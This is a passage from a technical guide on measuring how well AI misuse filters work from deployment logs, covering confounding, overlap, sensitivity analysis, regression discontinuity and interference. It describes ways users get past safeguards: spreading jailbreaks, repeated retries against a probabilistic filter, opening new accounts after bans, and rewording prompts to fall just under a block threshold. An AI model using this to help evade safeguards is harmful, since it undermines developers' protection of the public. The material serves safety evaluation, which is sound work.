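Developers tend to tighten filters when misuse is high, and unusually high misuse tends to fall anyway. In a hypothetical example, a jailbreak spreads on a forum, and the misuse rate per 10,000 conversations rises over four weeks from 20 to 30, 60 and then 100. The developer tightens the filter at the end of the fourth week. Without intervention, the rate would have fallen to 70, 45, 25 and 20 over the next four weeks as people lost interest, an average of 40. The same release includes a model update that cuts misuse by 25%, lowering the average to 30. The filter cuts the remaining misuse by 20%, to 24.

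| Comparison | Before | After | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the peak week | 100 | 24 | −76% |
| With the four weeks before the change | 52.5 | 24 | −54% |
| With the rate before the jailbreak | 20 | 24 | +20% |
| What the filter did | 30 | 24 | −20% |

Of the drop of 76 from the peak, 6 came from the filter, 10 from the model update and 60 from waning interest. A developer could report anything from a great success to a failure, depending on the starting date it chose.

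AIPW doesn't solve this. If the covariates include the date, every conversation before the change has a propensity of 0 and every one after it has a propensity of 1, so there is no overlap. If they exclude the date, a confounder is missing. Adjusting for prompt content helps with one part of the problem, since the recorded prompts would show a drop in people pasting in the jailbreak. It doesn't separate the filter's effect from the effects of the model update or a wave of account bans in the same week.

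Difference-in-differences can help when one group didn't get the filter. It subtracts that group's change in misuse from the treated group's, assuming that both would have changed by the same amount without the filter (parallel trends). This assumption fails if the jailbreak spread among consumers, who got the filter, but not among business customers, who didn't. Misuse by business customers wouldn't have surged, so subtracting its change would remove almost none of the natural decline in consumer misuse.

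Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, explain that the parallel-trends assumption fails when the influence of a hidden factor, such as users' intent on an online platform, changes over time. Their method uses two kinds of proxy for this factor, one related to the outcome's trend (such as past use of unrelated features) and one related to which group a user belongs to (such as network latency). The method suits a developer who randomised a filter for a few weeks, then gave it to everyone in the experiment and wants to know its longer-term effect, provided that a separate group of users never got it. So far they have tested it only in simulations, including one based on an Alzheimer's trial.

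A simpler check is to repeat the comparison at placebo dates, when nobody changed the filter, and see whether it still finds an effect. These dates should be earlier peaks in misuse that the developer left alone. Random dates would be misleading because the developer changed the filter at a peak. If misuse fell by about 60% after the earlier peaks, the filter did not cause most of the 76% fall.

The analyst can also look at outcomes that the filter can't affect. If fraud fell as steeply as biology misuse after a biology filter went live, something else was probably reducing both. But if fraud held steady, a jailbreak that people used only for biology could still confound the estimate. The outcome must be one that the suspected confounder also affects, and it shouldn't be something that blocked users might turn to instead.

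### Data from after the change

The covariates should exclude any logged variable that the safeguard itself can change, including when unconfoundedness is in doubt. Adjusting for such variables can bias the estimate even in a randomised experiment.

Suppose a developer randomly assigns half of 2,000 risky conversations to a new filter. Each half has 200 determined users and 800 casual ones. Among users who continue past the first response, 30% of determined users and 5% of casual users get a harmful output. Without the filter everyone continues, so 100 of the 1,000 conversations are harmful. The filter's only effect is to make three-quarters of the casual users give up after a block, which reduces the number to 70. The misuse rate per conversation falls from 10% to 7%.

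An analyst who compares only conversations with a later turn gets the opposite result. With the filter, 70 of the 400 conversations that continue are harmful (17.5%), compared with 10% without it. The filter seems to make misuse much worse because it removed the casual users from the comparison. Athey and colleagues describe the same error in recommender systems, where analysts often study only the items that led to a success.

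Risk scores can cause this problem too. If each block raises an account's score, a moderately risky user with the filter can end up with the same score as a far riskier user without it. Comparing accounts with equal scores then makes the filter look better than it is. The developer should save each account's score from just before assignment and score all prompts with one fixed version of the moderation classifier. Earlier turns are safe covariates if the safeguard could not yet have affected them.

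### How DML compares with randomised trials

The best evidence on whether rich company logs satisfy unconfoundedness comes from advertising. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 randomised experiments on Facebook, with a median of about 7.4 million users per experiment. Many experiments measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, which gave 1,673 results to compare.

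In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose a control group that couldn't see the ad. Typically, 77% of the other users saw it. Whether they did depended on how often they visited and which ads won Facebook's automated auctions. The trial gives the true effect on those who saw the ad. Gordon and colleagues then set the control group aside and tried to estimate that effect by comparing people who saw the ad with people who could have but didn't. They had over 5,000 features per user, including Facebook's own prediction of how likely the person was to respond. They used DML with neural networks and a simpler method that compares people with similar propensity scores.

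The table gives median lift, which is the percentage by which the ad increased the outcome over what would have happened without it. The last column is the median gap, in percentage points, between the DML estimate and the trial result.

| Outcome | Trial | DML | Propensity matching | DML's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 |
| Middle, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 |
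| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 |

DML came closer to the trial result than a naive comparison did about four times in five, but its estimate still differed significantly from that result in about three-quarters of cases. Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook chose ads using information that it updated for every auction, but it didn't keep that information for later analysis. Most of the user features came from the Sunday before the campaign.

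This weakens the argument that developers can trust their logs because they wrote the rule. Facebook also wrote its rule, but it had no record of the rule's inputs at the moment of each decision. Gordon and colleagues cite one encouraging counterexample. In a 2021 study, Tunuguntla built his own system for bidding on ads, kept the data on every bid, and recovered the effect that a randomised trial had found.

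How well the Facebook result applies to a filter depends on how the filter was assigned. The result is a poor guide to random refusals when the developer can rerun the exact model on the exact input, because nothing comparable was possible for the ads. It is a much better guide to rollouts based on changing risk scores or customers' own choices. DML was less accurate for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, which resemble filters aimed at accounts with a record of misuse. It was also less accurate when more of the eligible users saw the ad, because fewer were left for comparison. More favourably for filters, errors were smaller when the outcome was rare without the ad.

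Filters may have larger effects than ads, but errors of this size would still matter. If a filter halves misuse, its true lift is −50%, and an error of 57 points in the wrong direction would produce an estimate of a 7% increase.

The job-training comparison by Chou and colleagues gives slightly more reason to expect a warning when an estimate is unreliable. The AI reviewer in their package did not certify the estimate in 19 of the 20 runs with the survey that gave the larger errors, because the two groups overlapped so poorly. But in the Facebook study, overlap was plausible and the main problem was missing information, which an overlap check can't detect.

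### How strong would a missing confounder have to be?

If the analyst can't rule out a missing confounder, the next best thing is to calculate how much damage one could do. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a way to do this for linear regression that needs only two guesses. One is R_T², the share of the remaining variation in treatment that the hidden confounder explains once the regression has accounted for the covariates. The other is R_Y², the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that it explains, given treatment and covariates. The size of the bias is then

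√[ R_Y² × R_T² / (1 − R_T²) ] × (residual spread of Y / residual spread of T),

where the spreads are standard deviations. As Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, note, this bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

The robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both coverage and misuse that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. In the two-type example, with an effect of −2.4 points, it is about 6%. This is a more demanding threshold than it sounds, because nothing in a log explains much of the variation in a rare outcome. A confounder that explained only 1% of the remaining variation in misuse would have to explain 27% of the remaining variation in coverage to reduce the estimate to zero.

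Cinelli and colleagues judge whether such a confounder is plausible by comparing it with the covariates in the log. In the example, risk type explains about 18% of the variation in coverage and 8% in misuse. A second confounder as strong as risk type could therefore account for the whole estimate. A developer who knows that reviewers also used private notes on each account has reason to take that possibility seriously.

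Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the method to estimates that use machine learning, including AIPW. The bias is again an average product of errors in the outcome model and the inverse probability weights, this time caused by the missing confounder. For the ATE, its size is at most

√(R_Y² × G) × S.

G is the proportional increase in the average of 1/[e(1 − e)] when the propensity e also depends on the hidden confounder. The analyst can estimate S from the log.

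In the mislabelled version of the two-type example, the estimate was about half the true effect even though the true risk type explains only 2% of the remaining variation in misuse. G is 5% and S is 0.38. With these values, the formula allows a bias of up to 1.23 points, and the actual bias is 1.16 points.

An older measure, Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma), applies to matched pairs in which one conversation was treated and the other wasn't. Γ is the most that a hidden confounder could multiply the odds that a given member of the pair was the treated one. With Γ = 1, each was equally likely to be treated. With Γ = 3, the probability for either one could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Suppose that exactly one conversation was harmful in each of 100 pairs, and in 70 of these it was the one without the filter. The result stays statistically significant up to a Γ of about 1.6. Kireyev, who uses this measure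 for refusals, treats 3 or more as strong.

Γ describes the worst case, which Chernozhukov and colleagues argue is stricter than necessary because the bias depends on averages. A related measure, from a 2006 paper by Tan, limits how much a hidden confounder can change any unit's odds of treatment. In the mislabelled example, the odds of having the filter are 0.38 for conversations labelled low-risk, but 3 for the 4,000 of them that are really high-risk. The odds differ eightfold, but G is only 5% because few conversations are mislabelled. An analyst who relied on the worst case would therefore have to allow for far more bias than the log could contain. Relying on averages avoids this, but the analyst would need a good reason to believe that the hidden differences are rare.

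## Whether similar prompts were handled both ways

The fourth premise is overlap, which means that conversations with the same covariates could have occurred with or without the filter, so 0 < e(x) < 1 for almost every x.

Overlap in this sense is a weak requirement. A propensity of 0.9999 satisfies it, but an unfiltered conversation with that propensity gets a weight of 10,000. The usual guarantees for AIPW with machine learning therefore assume strict overlap, meaning that η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for some fixed η above zero, so no weight can exceed 1/η.

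Some effects can be estimated with only half of this condition. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that the ATT requires only e(x) ≤ 1 − η, so that every filtered conversation has comparable unfiltered ones. The effect on unfiltered conversations requires only e(x) ≥ η. The earlier rule turns a filter on for every account with a risk score above 0.7 and for a random 10% of the others. Under that rule, the developer can use the log to estimate what would happen if it extended the filter to the remaining low-scoring accounts, but not what the filter has achieved so far, because every high-scoring account had it.

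### Why a fixed rule leaves no overlap

When the treatment is the block itself, a fixed rule based on the prompt leaves no overlap, because the full prompt determines the decision. An analyst can hide this problem by describing the prompts in less detail. Suppose a log has 1,000 prompts about growing bacteria, and the filter blocked 600 of them. If the covariates record only the topic, the propensity is 0.6 for all 1,000, and overlap looks excellent only because the covariates omit the risk score, which is a confounder. The filter allowed the other 400 prompts because their risk scores were low, and only 1% of them got a harmful answer. If 30% of the blocked prompts would have got one, the blocks prevented 180 harmful answers, but the analyst would apply the 1% rate to the blocked prompts and estimate 6.

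Overlap is more plausible for the model's own refusals, because they are partly random. It is also possible when the treatment is having the filter switched on, because the probability of treatment then depends on how the developer chose which accounts got the filter.

### More covariates, less overlap

The bacteria example is an extreme case of a general tradeoff. Adding covariates makes a missing confounder less likely, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict. D'Amour and colleagues show that with many covariates, strict overlap is a much stronger assumption than it appears.

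Their argument starts from a classifier that predicts whether a unit was treated or a control. The best possible classifier always picks the likelier group, so for a unit with covariates x it is right with probability e(x) or 1 − e(x), whichever is larger. Under strict overlap, neither can exceed 1 − η. If η is 0.1, no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time, whether it uses ten covariates or the 1,024 numbers of an embedding. As the number of covariates grows, the average covariate must therefore add almost no new information about which units were treated.

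The same reasoning limits how much the two groups can differ in their average covariates. For groups of equal size and p independent covariates, each measured in standard deviations, the average gap between the group means is at most

√[1/(η(1 − η)) − 4] / √p.

With η = 0.1, the limit is 0.67 standard deviations for 16 covariates but only 0.08 for 1,024. With 1,024 covariates, filtered and unfiltered conversations would therefore have to be nearly identical in a typical covariate. Random assignment would produce such similar groups, but a developer who targets risky accounts probably wouldn't.

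The limit is looser for a real embedding, because its numbers are correlated. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a case in which extra covariates don't reduce overlap. If coverage depends only on an account's risk score and chance, the prompt doesn't help predict coverage once the score is known, so overlap in the score guarantees overlap in all the other covariates. This doesn't help with a deterministic rule, because the score itself then has no overlap.

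Developers can use the classifier's accuracy to test for poor overlap. If a model predicts treatment with 99% accuracy on conversations it wasn't trained on, at most 10% of the log can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. Low accuracy doesn't show that overlap is good, because the classifier may just be bad. For example, if a propensity model predicts 0.5 for every conversation, overlap will look perfect whether or not it is.

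### Twenty controls

Suppose that in the two-type example the filter had covered 99.9% of the 20,000 high-risk conversations instead of 75%. Overlap still holds, but only 20 high-risk conversations went without the filter. With a true misuse rate of 20%, about four of them would be harmful, and the standard error of that rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 20) = 0.089,

or about 9 percentage points. The filter's true effect on high-risk conversations is −10 points, so a typical 95% interval would run from about −28 to +8. In roughly one log in five, two or fewer of the 20 controls would be harmful, and the filter would appear to do nothing or to increase misuse.

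Each of the 20 has a weight of 1,000. If a grader relabeled just one of them, the estimated effect for the whole log of 100,000 conversations would move by one percentage point, which is large compared with the true ATE of −2.4 points.

Enlarging the log reduces the standard error slowly. To reduce it to 2 points, the developer would need 400 controls, which would take 400,000 high-risk conversations at the same coverage. It could also get 400 controls by letting a random 2% of the original 20,000 conversations through (randomised pass-through).

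The reason those 20 conversations went unfiltered also matters. They are probably a fair sample if a server failed for a few seconds, but not if staff had exempted a few trusted researchers. With so few controls, the analyst has little chance of noticing the problem.

### Capping, dropping and reweighting

The table shows the average result of each remedy for extreme weights in this example, assuming that the estimated propensities are right. The outcome models are also right, except in the third row, where m̂0 predicts 5% misuse for unfiltered high-risk conversations instead of 20%.

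| Method | High-risk share of the average | Estimated effect (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AIPW | 20% | −2.4 | 1.8 |
| Clipping at 0.05 | 20% | −2.4 | 0.08 |
| Clipping at 0.05, wrong outcome model | 20% | +0.5 | 0.08 |
| Trimming to 0.1–0.9 | 0% | −0.5 | 0.06 |
| Overlap weights | 0.1% | −0.5 | 0.07 |

*Clipping* caps the weights. With a limit of 0.05, no weight can exceed 20, so the 20 high-risk controls lose 98% of their influence. The estimand is still the ATE over all traffic, but for high-risk conversations the estimate now depends almost entirely on the outcome model. In the third row, clipping leaves nearly all of that model's error in place, whereas ordinary AIPW would have corrected it on average. As a result, a filter that halves misuse appears to increase it, with a small standard error. The analyst can't assume that m̂0 is right for high-risk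 conversations, because there are only those 20 controls to fit it on.

*How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (Dorn, 2025) shows that clipping can still give valid confidence intervals if the limit shrinks as the log grows. The limit must be high enough to control the weights but low enough that clipping affects few units. Dorn's rule sets it where a bound on the bias equals the estimated standard error. The rule uses only treatments and propensities, so the analyst can fix the limit before looking at outcomes. In simulations with very weak overlap, the 95% intervals contained the truth 93.5% of the time with 10,000 observations and 95.3% with 100,000. Weaker overlap requires more accurate learned models. In the worst case, both models' errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/3), instead of the usual n^(−1/4).

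*Trimming* drops units with extreme propensities. *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) gives the best-known rule, which is to drop units with propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9. An earlier version of the paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), derives the rule by minimising the variance of the estimate. Trimming shrinks the sample but removes the units that add the most noise. If outcomes are equally variable across units, dropping a unit lowers the variance when its value of 1/[e(1 − e)], where e is its propensity, is more than twice the average among the units kept. The 0.1 cut-off came within 4% of the lowest possible variance for every distribution of propensities that Crump and colleagues tried. On data from the job-training programme that Chou and colleagues also used, the optimal rule kept 312 of 2,675 people.

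Trimming changes which conversations the estimate covers. The first prompts it removes are those that almost always get the filter, and these are often the most dangerous. In the example, it discards all 20,000 high-risk conversations, which account for 2,000 of the 2,400 harmful outputs the filter prevents. The estimate of −0.5 points is correct for the remaining low-risk conversations, but a developer who presented it as the filter's overall effect would understate that effect almost fivefold.

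*Overlap weights* avoid a sharp cut-off by weighting each unit by e(1 − e). Units with a propensity of 0.5 count most, and the weight falls towards zero as the propensity approaches 0 or 1. Crump and colleagues show that this is the weighted average that can be estimated most precisely, again if outcomes are equally variable everywhere. The estimate describes conversations whose treatment was most uncertain, which may suit a developer considering a small change to the coverage rule. Here, though, overlap weighting is nearly the same as trimming, because high-risk conversations have a weight of 0.001 and low-risk ones 0.19.

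The bias from trimming is the share of units dropped multiplied by the difference in effect between dropped and kept units. Here, that is 20% of 9.5 points, or 1.9 points. The bias can be much smaller, as in Dorn's reanalysis of hospital data on right heart catheterisation, where the 0.1 rule discards 18% of patients. After trimming, the procedure was estimated to raise mortality by 5.8 percentage points, and keeping everyone with clipped weights gave 6.1. The two figures imply an effect of 7.4 points among the discarded patients, which is not distinguishable from the effect among the rest. The bias is unlikely to be this small for filters, because developers design them to have the largest effect where they apply most often.

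### Trimming with a correction

Trimming can also destroy double robustness. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated study of 10,000 units in which the propensity model was right and the outcome model wrong, so a doubly robust estimator should have worked. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% of the time without trimming, 71% with a cut-off of 0.05, and 34% with a cut-off of 0.10. As with clipping, this happens because the weighted residuals can't correct the outcome model for units that the analyst has dropped.

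Ma and colleagues trim the extreme units, then estimate what those units would have contributed. For the misuse rate without the filter, let a = 1 − ê(X) be the estimated chance that a conversation goes unfiltered, and let R(a) be the average of (1 − T)(Y − m̂0(X)) among conversations with that chance. The AIPW correction averages R(a)/a, which is unstable when a is tiny. But R(0) must be zero if either the propensity model or the outcome model is right. With the right propensities, no conversation at a = 0 goes unfiltered, and with the right outcome model, the residuals average zero at every a. So as a approaches zero, R(a)/a approaches the slope of R at zero. Ma and colleagues estimate this slope by fitting a cubic curve to R, and use it in place of the missing correction for each trimmed unit. In the same simulation, the share of intervals containing the truth returned to 94–95%.

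The improvement can be large in real data. In an analysis of how joining a retirement savings plan affects financial assets, the ordinary doubly robust estimate was a loss of $13,042 (standard error $16,223). Two observations with weights of about 31 and 98 produced this result. The corrected estimate was a gain of $8,864 (standard error $2,471), which agrees with earlier research.

For a filter, this method extrapolates from prompts that usually get the filter to prompts that almost always do. This is reasonable if coverage rises gradually with risk and the outcome model's error also changes gradually. It fails if the prompts that almost always get the filter are of a different kind. In the two-type example, a is 0.75 for low-risk conversations and 0.001 for high-risk ones, with no values in between, so there are hardly any points to fit a curve to. Ma and colleagues, like Dorn, assume that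 no propensity is exactly 0 or 1.

### Adjusting only for what predicts the outcome

Another approach is to remove covariates that predict treatment but are unrelated to misuse, instead of removing conversations. For example, if a developer rolls out a filter one data centre at a time, the data centre perfectly predicts whether the filter covers a conversation. If the data centre is unrelated to misuse, adjusting for it destroys overlap without removing any confounding.

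With text, it is hard to know which features to leave out. A 2020 review by Keith and colleagues listed the consequences of D'Amour's result for text as an open problem. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) offers a solution for cases where the treatment is a property of the text itself, such as whether an email is polite. Given the full text, the propensity is always 0 or 1, as it is for a filter that reads prompts. An email's topic may affect how quickly people reply, but many of the words that make it polite carry no other important information. An analyst who could discard those words would find polite and rude emails that are otherwise alike.

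Gui and Veitch let the outcome determine what to keep. They reduce each text to two numbers, h(X) = (m0(X), m1(X)), its expected outcomes without and with the treatment. Their theorem says that the effect on the treated texts, holding the rest of the text fixed, is

E{ E[Y | h(X), T = 1] − E[Y | h(X), T = 0] | T = 1 }.

It has three conditions. The text must contain every common cause of treatment and outcome, and readers must perceive the property the writer intended. Overlap must also hold given the parts of the text that matter for the outcome, though it need not hold given the whole text.

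The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the outcome from the text, with separate outputs for treated and untreated texts. A third output predicts treatment, but only to stop training from discarding information about confounders. This step uses cross-fitting.
2. Estimate the propensity from the two predicted outcomes alone. With two inputs instead of 1,024, this is a much easier learning problem.
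3. Put the predictions into the AIPW score for the ATT.

The confidence intervals are valid in large samples if the outcome model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the propensity is a smooth function of the two numbers, and strict overlap holds given those numbers.

Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was a rating of five stars rather than one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcome so that the true effect was 1 or 0. Across eight settings, the new method's average bias was between 0.002 and 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a method that used only the outcome model. The naive comparison was off by more than 1 in every setting. The new method's 95% intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of simulations, which is too low, but higher than the outcome-only method's 2% or less.

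The results depended heavily on the method used in the second step. Logistic regression did as well as any other, but with a nearest-neighbour method the intervals contained the true value at most 39% of the time, even though the theory allows its use.

They also analysed real complaints to a US financial regulator. Polite complaints were 4 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness made a timely response 20 points more likely.

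### A filter that always blocks one kind of prompt

This method can help when a filter blocks prompts partly for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, a filter might block every message containing the word "explosive", including some about mining or film effects, but miss equally risky messages with other wording. An analyst can then compare blocked and unblocked messages with the same predicted harm.

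Suppose the filter blocks every request for help with making a nerve agent. The method requires m0(X), the chance that the model would have given a harmful answer, but no such request has ever reached the model. The network will still output a number, based on the most similar unblocked prompts, such as chemistry homework. If that number is 2%, the nerve-agent requests are grouped with homework questions that have a 2% risk, most of which got through. The estimated propensity might be 0.3, which suggests ample overlap. If the filter blocked 1,000 of these requests and half would have drawn a harmful answer, it prevented 500 harmful answers, but the estimate would be 20.

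This overlap violation is real rather than apparent because the feature that triggers the block also determines the harm, so the third condition of the theorem fails. Gui and Veitch note that the propensity given h(X) reveals such failures only if the outcome predictions are good, and here they can't be. The method therefore works best for filters that often base decisions on features irrelevant to harm. When a filter's blocks follow real danger more closely, the log provides less information about how much harm the filter prevents.

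### Comparing messages on either side of a threshold

Regression discontinuity can directly use a fixed rule, such as a filter that blocks every message with a score of at least c. In place of overlap, the method assumes continuity, which means that average outcomes would change smoothly as the score passes c if the treatment did not change there. Any jump in average outcomes at c is then the effect of the block.

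In practice, other things also affect who gets treated, so the treatment rate may jump by less than 100%. The effect at the threshold is then

(jump in average outcome at c) / (jump in treatment rate at c).

For example, if the share of messages blocked jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and later violations per user fall by 0.06, a block prevents 0.12 violations on average. This is called a fuzzy design, and it measures the effect on messages for which being blocked depends on which side of the threshold they fall.

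Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied Facebook comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. The study used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design because users could report comments with low scores, and other systems could exempt comments with high ones. The analysis included comments within 0.05 of a threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave more weight to those closest to it.

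Deleting a comment reduced the number of its author's later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. Over 28 days, the reduction was 0.19 comments for first-time offenders and 0.28 for repeat offenders. The next table shows the effect on the rest of the thread, for threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time.

| Later comments in the thread | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion | 95% interval |
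|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
| Hidden or deleted comments | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Hidden or deleted comments by other users | not given | −0.88 | −1.53 to −0.22 |

In longer threads, the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

To check the design, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the analysis on behaviour from before each comment, which a deletion can't have affected, and found no significant jumps. They also looked for an unusual number of comments just below the threshold, which would suggest that people were rewording comments to avoid deletion, and found none. Facebook users don't see their scores, and most have little reason to experiment. The second check matters more for chatbots, because people trying to get dangerous help experiment with their wording, and those who succeed end up just below the threshold.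 Messages on either side of it would then come from different kinds of users.

Regression discontinuity adds little to grading answers when the outcome of interest is harmful output. A blocked message never produces a harmful answer, so blocking at the threshold lowers the rate of harmful answers by the rate among messages that score just below it. The method is more useful for studying what users do afterwards, which an analyst can't learn by grading answers.

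In either case, the result applies only to borderline messages. In the earlier threshold example, the filter blocked 2,000 messages with scores above 0.8 and prevented 1,200 harmful answers, or 0.6 per block. If a block at exactly 0.8 prevents only 0.2 harmful answers on average, applying that figure to all 2,000 blocks gives 400, a third of the true number. In the Facebook study, hiding comments had no detectable effect, but it might have had one at a higher threshold. The study also compared deleted comments with hidden ones rather than untouched ones, so it may understate the effect of deletion.

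## Users who retry, move elsewhere or adapt

The methods so far assume that a conversation's outcome depends only on whether the filter covered that conversation. But a user who is blocked in one conversation may start another, and a user who finds a wording that works may post it on a forum. Statisticians call it interference when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome, and the fifth premise is that this doesn't happen.

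The usual notation, Yi(1) and Yi(0), rules out interference. In a log of n conversations, conversation i could have a different outcome for every pattern of coverage, Yi(t1, t2, …, tn), and ten conversations allow 1,024 patterns. When we write only Yi(1) and Yi(0), we assume that the other conversations' coverage doesn't affect conversation i's outcome. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) treats this as the special case in which the outcome depends only on a unit's own treatment.

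If filter coverage elsewhere does affect an account's outcome, AIPW still produces an estimate, but of a different quantity. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 account holders want a dangerous answer, and the developer randomly assigns half of all accounts to a filter that blocks every such request. The 500 people without the filter get the answer. The other 500 open new accounts, which the filter doesn't cover yet, and get it too. The log then has 5,000 filtered accounts with no misuse and 5,500 unfiltered ones, of which 1,000 (18.2%) received a harmful output.

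The estimated effect is −18.2 percentage points, although the misuse rate would have been only 10% without a filter. Leaving out accounts opened after the launch would give −10 points, which is correct for a filter that covers everyone. But the filter has so far prevented no misuse, because all 1,000 people got what they wanted. Neither randomisation nor perfect propensity and outcome models would prevent this error.

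### Four ways around a filter

| What the user does | Where the later answer appears | What the analyst needs to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Retries on the same account | Same log, same account | Outcomes per account over a long enough period |
| Opens another account | Same log, apparently a different user | A way to link accounts |
| Moves to another provider or an open-weight model | Not in the log | Evidence from outside the company |
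| Shares a wording that works | Other users' conversations, with or without the filter | Groups large enough to contain the sharing |

(An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, so its developer can't block requests or ban users.)

### Ten tries at a 90% filter

Suppose a filter refuses each attempt with probability 0.9, and a determined user tries up to ten times, stopping at the first answer. Without the filter, the first attempt would always succeed. The chance of at least one answer is

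1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

A 90% cut per message is therefore only a 35% cut per determined user.

The two figures differ because users send more messages when they are refused. Without the filter, 1,000 such users send 1,000 messages and get 1,000 harmful answers. With it, they send about 6,500 messages and get about 650 harmful answers. The number of harmful answers falls by about 35%, while the rate per message falls by about 90%. For 90% fewer of these users to succeed, the filter would have to refuse about 99% of attempts.

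The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that everyone has the same chance of success each time. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Chance of success | Users who succeed within ten tries |
|---|---|
| 10% on every attempt, independently | 65% |
| 20% per attempt for half of users, zero for the rest | 45% |
| One user in ten knows a wording that always works, and the others never succeed | 10% |
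| 10% at first, rising by five points after each refusal | 98% |

In all four cases, 10% of first attempts succeed, so a test that sends each prompt once couldn't tell them apart.

Some attackers learn from refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning. The lab sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. Most chatbot users are far less persistent, and public chat logs give some evidence of how often they retry.

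### What clustering by user fixes

Grouping conversations by account when calculating standard errors makes the confidence interval wider but doesn't move the estimate.

freeCodeCamp's *Product Experimentation for Collaborative AI Features* (2026) shows this with simulated data on 50,000 users in 50 workspaces, half of which had an AI tool. The tool added 0.80 minutes to the sessions of people who had it. It also added 0.20 minutes for some people in the other workspaces, who read their colleagues' AI-assisted work. A simple comparison of users gave an effect of 0.67 minutes with a standard error of 0.003. Analysing the data by workspace raised the standard error to 0.065, about 19 times as large, but the estimate was still 0.67.

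Putting the exposed control users in a separate category raised the estimate to 0.73 minutes. Spillover therefore accounted for 0.06 of the 0.13-minute shortfall, and chance differences between the two sets of workspaces accounted for the other 0.07. The wider interval allows for these chance differences but not for spillover.

The spillover made the tool look less effective than it was because control users also benefited from it. In the example with new accounts, the filter looked more effective than it was because blocked users moved their misuse to unfiltered accounts. An analyst can't tell whether an estimate is too high or too low without knowing how users react.

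### Larger units and longer windows

One remedy is to choose units large enough to contain the interference. Statisticians use the term partial interference when people affect each other only within separate groups. *Doubly Robust Estimation in Observational Studies with Partial Interference* (2018) develops estimators for this case and applies them to a cholera vaccine study. In a deployment log, a group could be all the accounts that share a payment card or device, and the outcome could be whether any of them received a harmful output in a given month.

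This depends on linking accounts correctly. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that the company had a system for detecting banned users who return. But it discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the attacker had kept talking to ChatGPT on that account. An analyst who hadn't linked the two accounts would have counted them as two people, one of whom stopped after a ban.

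Linking accounts is harder still when users hide on purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a single reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Stolen access keys cause the opposite error, because the criminals' requests appear in the log under the legitimate customer's account.

When groups aren't separate, an analyst can use an exposure mapping, which reduces everyone else's treatment to a short summary. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, distinguish the treatment a unit was assigned from the exposure it received. For a filter, the exposure might be

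ei = (Ti, whether the same person has an unfiltered account).

The analyst then compares outcomes between exposures and needs the probability of each exposure instead of the ordinary propensity score.

*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) points out that these probabilities differ between people even when the developer assigns the filter at random. If each account has a 50% chance of getting the filter, someone with two accounts has a 75% chance of having at least one without it, and someone with five has a 97% chance. People with five accounts may be more determined, so the analyst has to adjust for the number of accounts.

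The mapping must also be correct. *Degree of Interference* (2022) notes that causal inference under interference is impossible without assumptions about the structure of the interference. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (2026) argues that tests can't establish whether a mapping is correct. A developer therefore has to justify the mapping from knowledge of how users behave, and should check whether other plausible mappings change the result.

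In cluster randomisation, the developer assigns the filter to whole groups, such as customer organisations or countries, so colleagues who share prompts have the same filter. The freeCodeCamp tutorial gives 30 clusters as a common working minimum, below which the usual standard errors can be too small. But a jailbreak posted on a public forum can reach every cluster in a day. For non-randomised rollouts, *Difference-in-Differences Under Network Interference* (2025) offers a doubly robust method that estimates direct and spillover effects if a version of parallel trends holds for the network.

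A longer outcome window includes later retries. If a blocked user returns three days later and succeeds, an analysis that stops after 24 hours counts the harm as prevented. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would make a 60-day window impossible unless the company kept a record of the outcomes after deleting the text.

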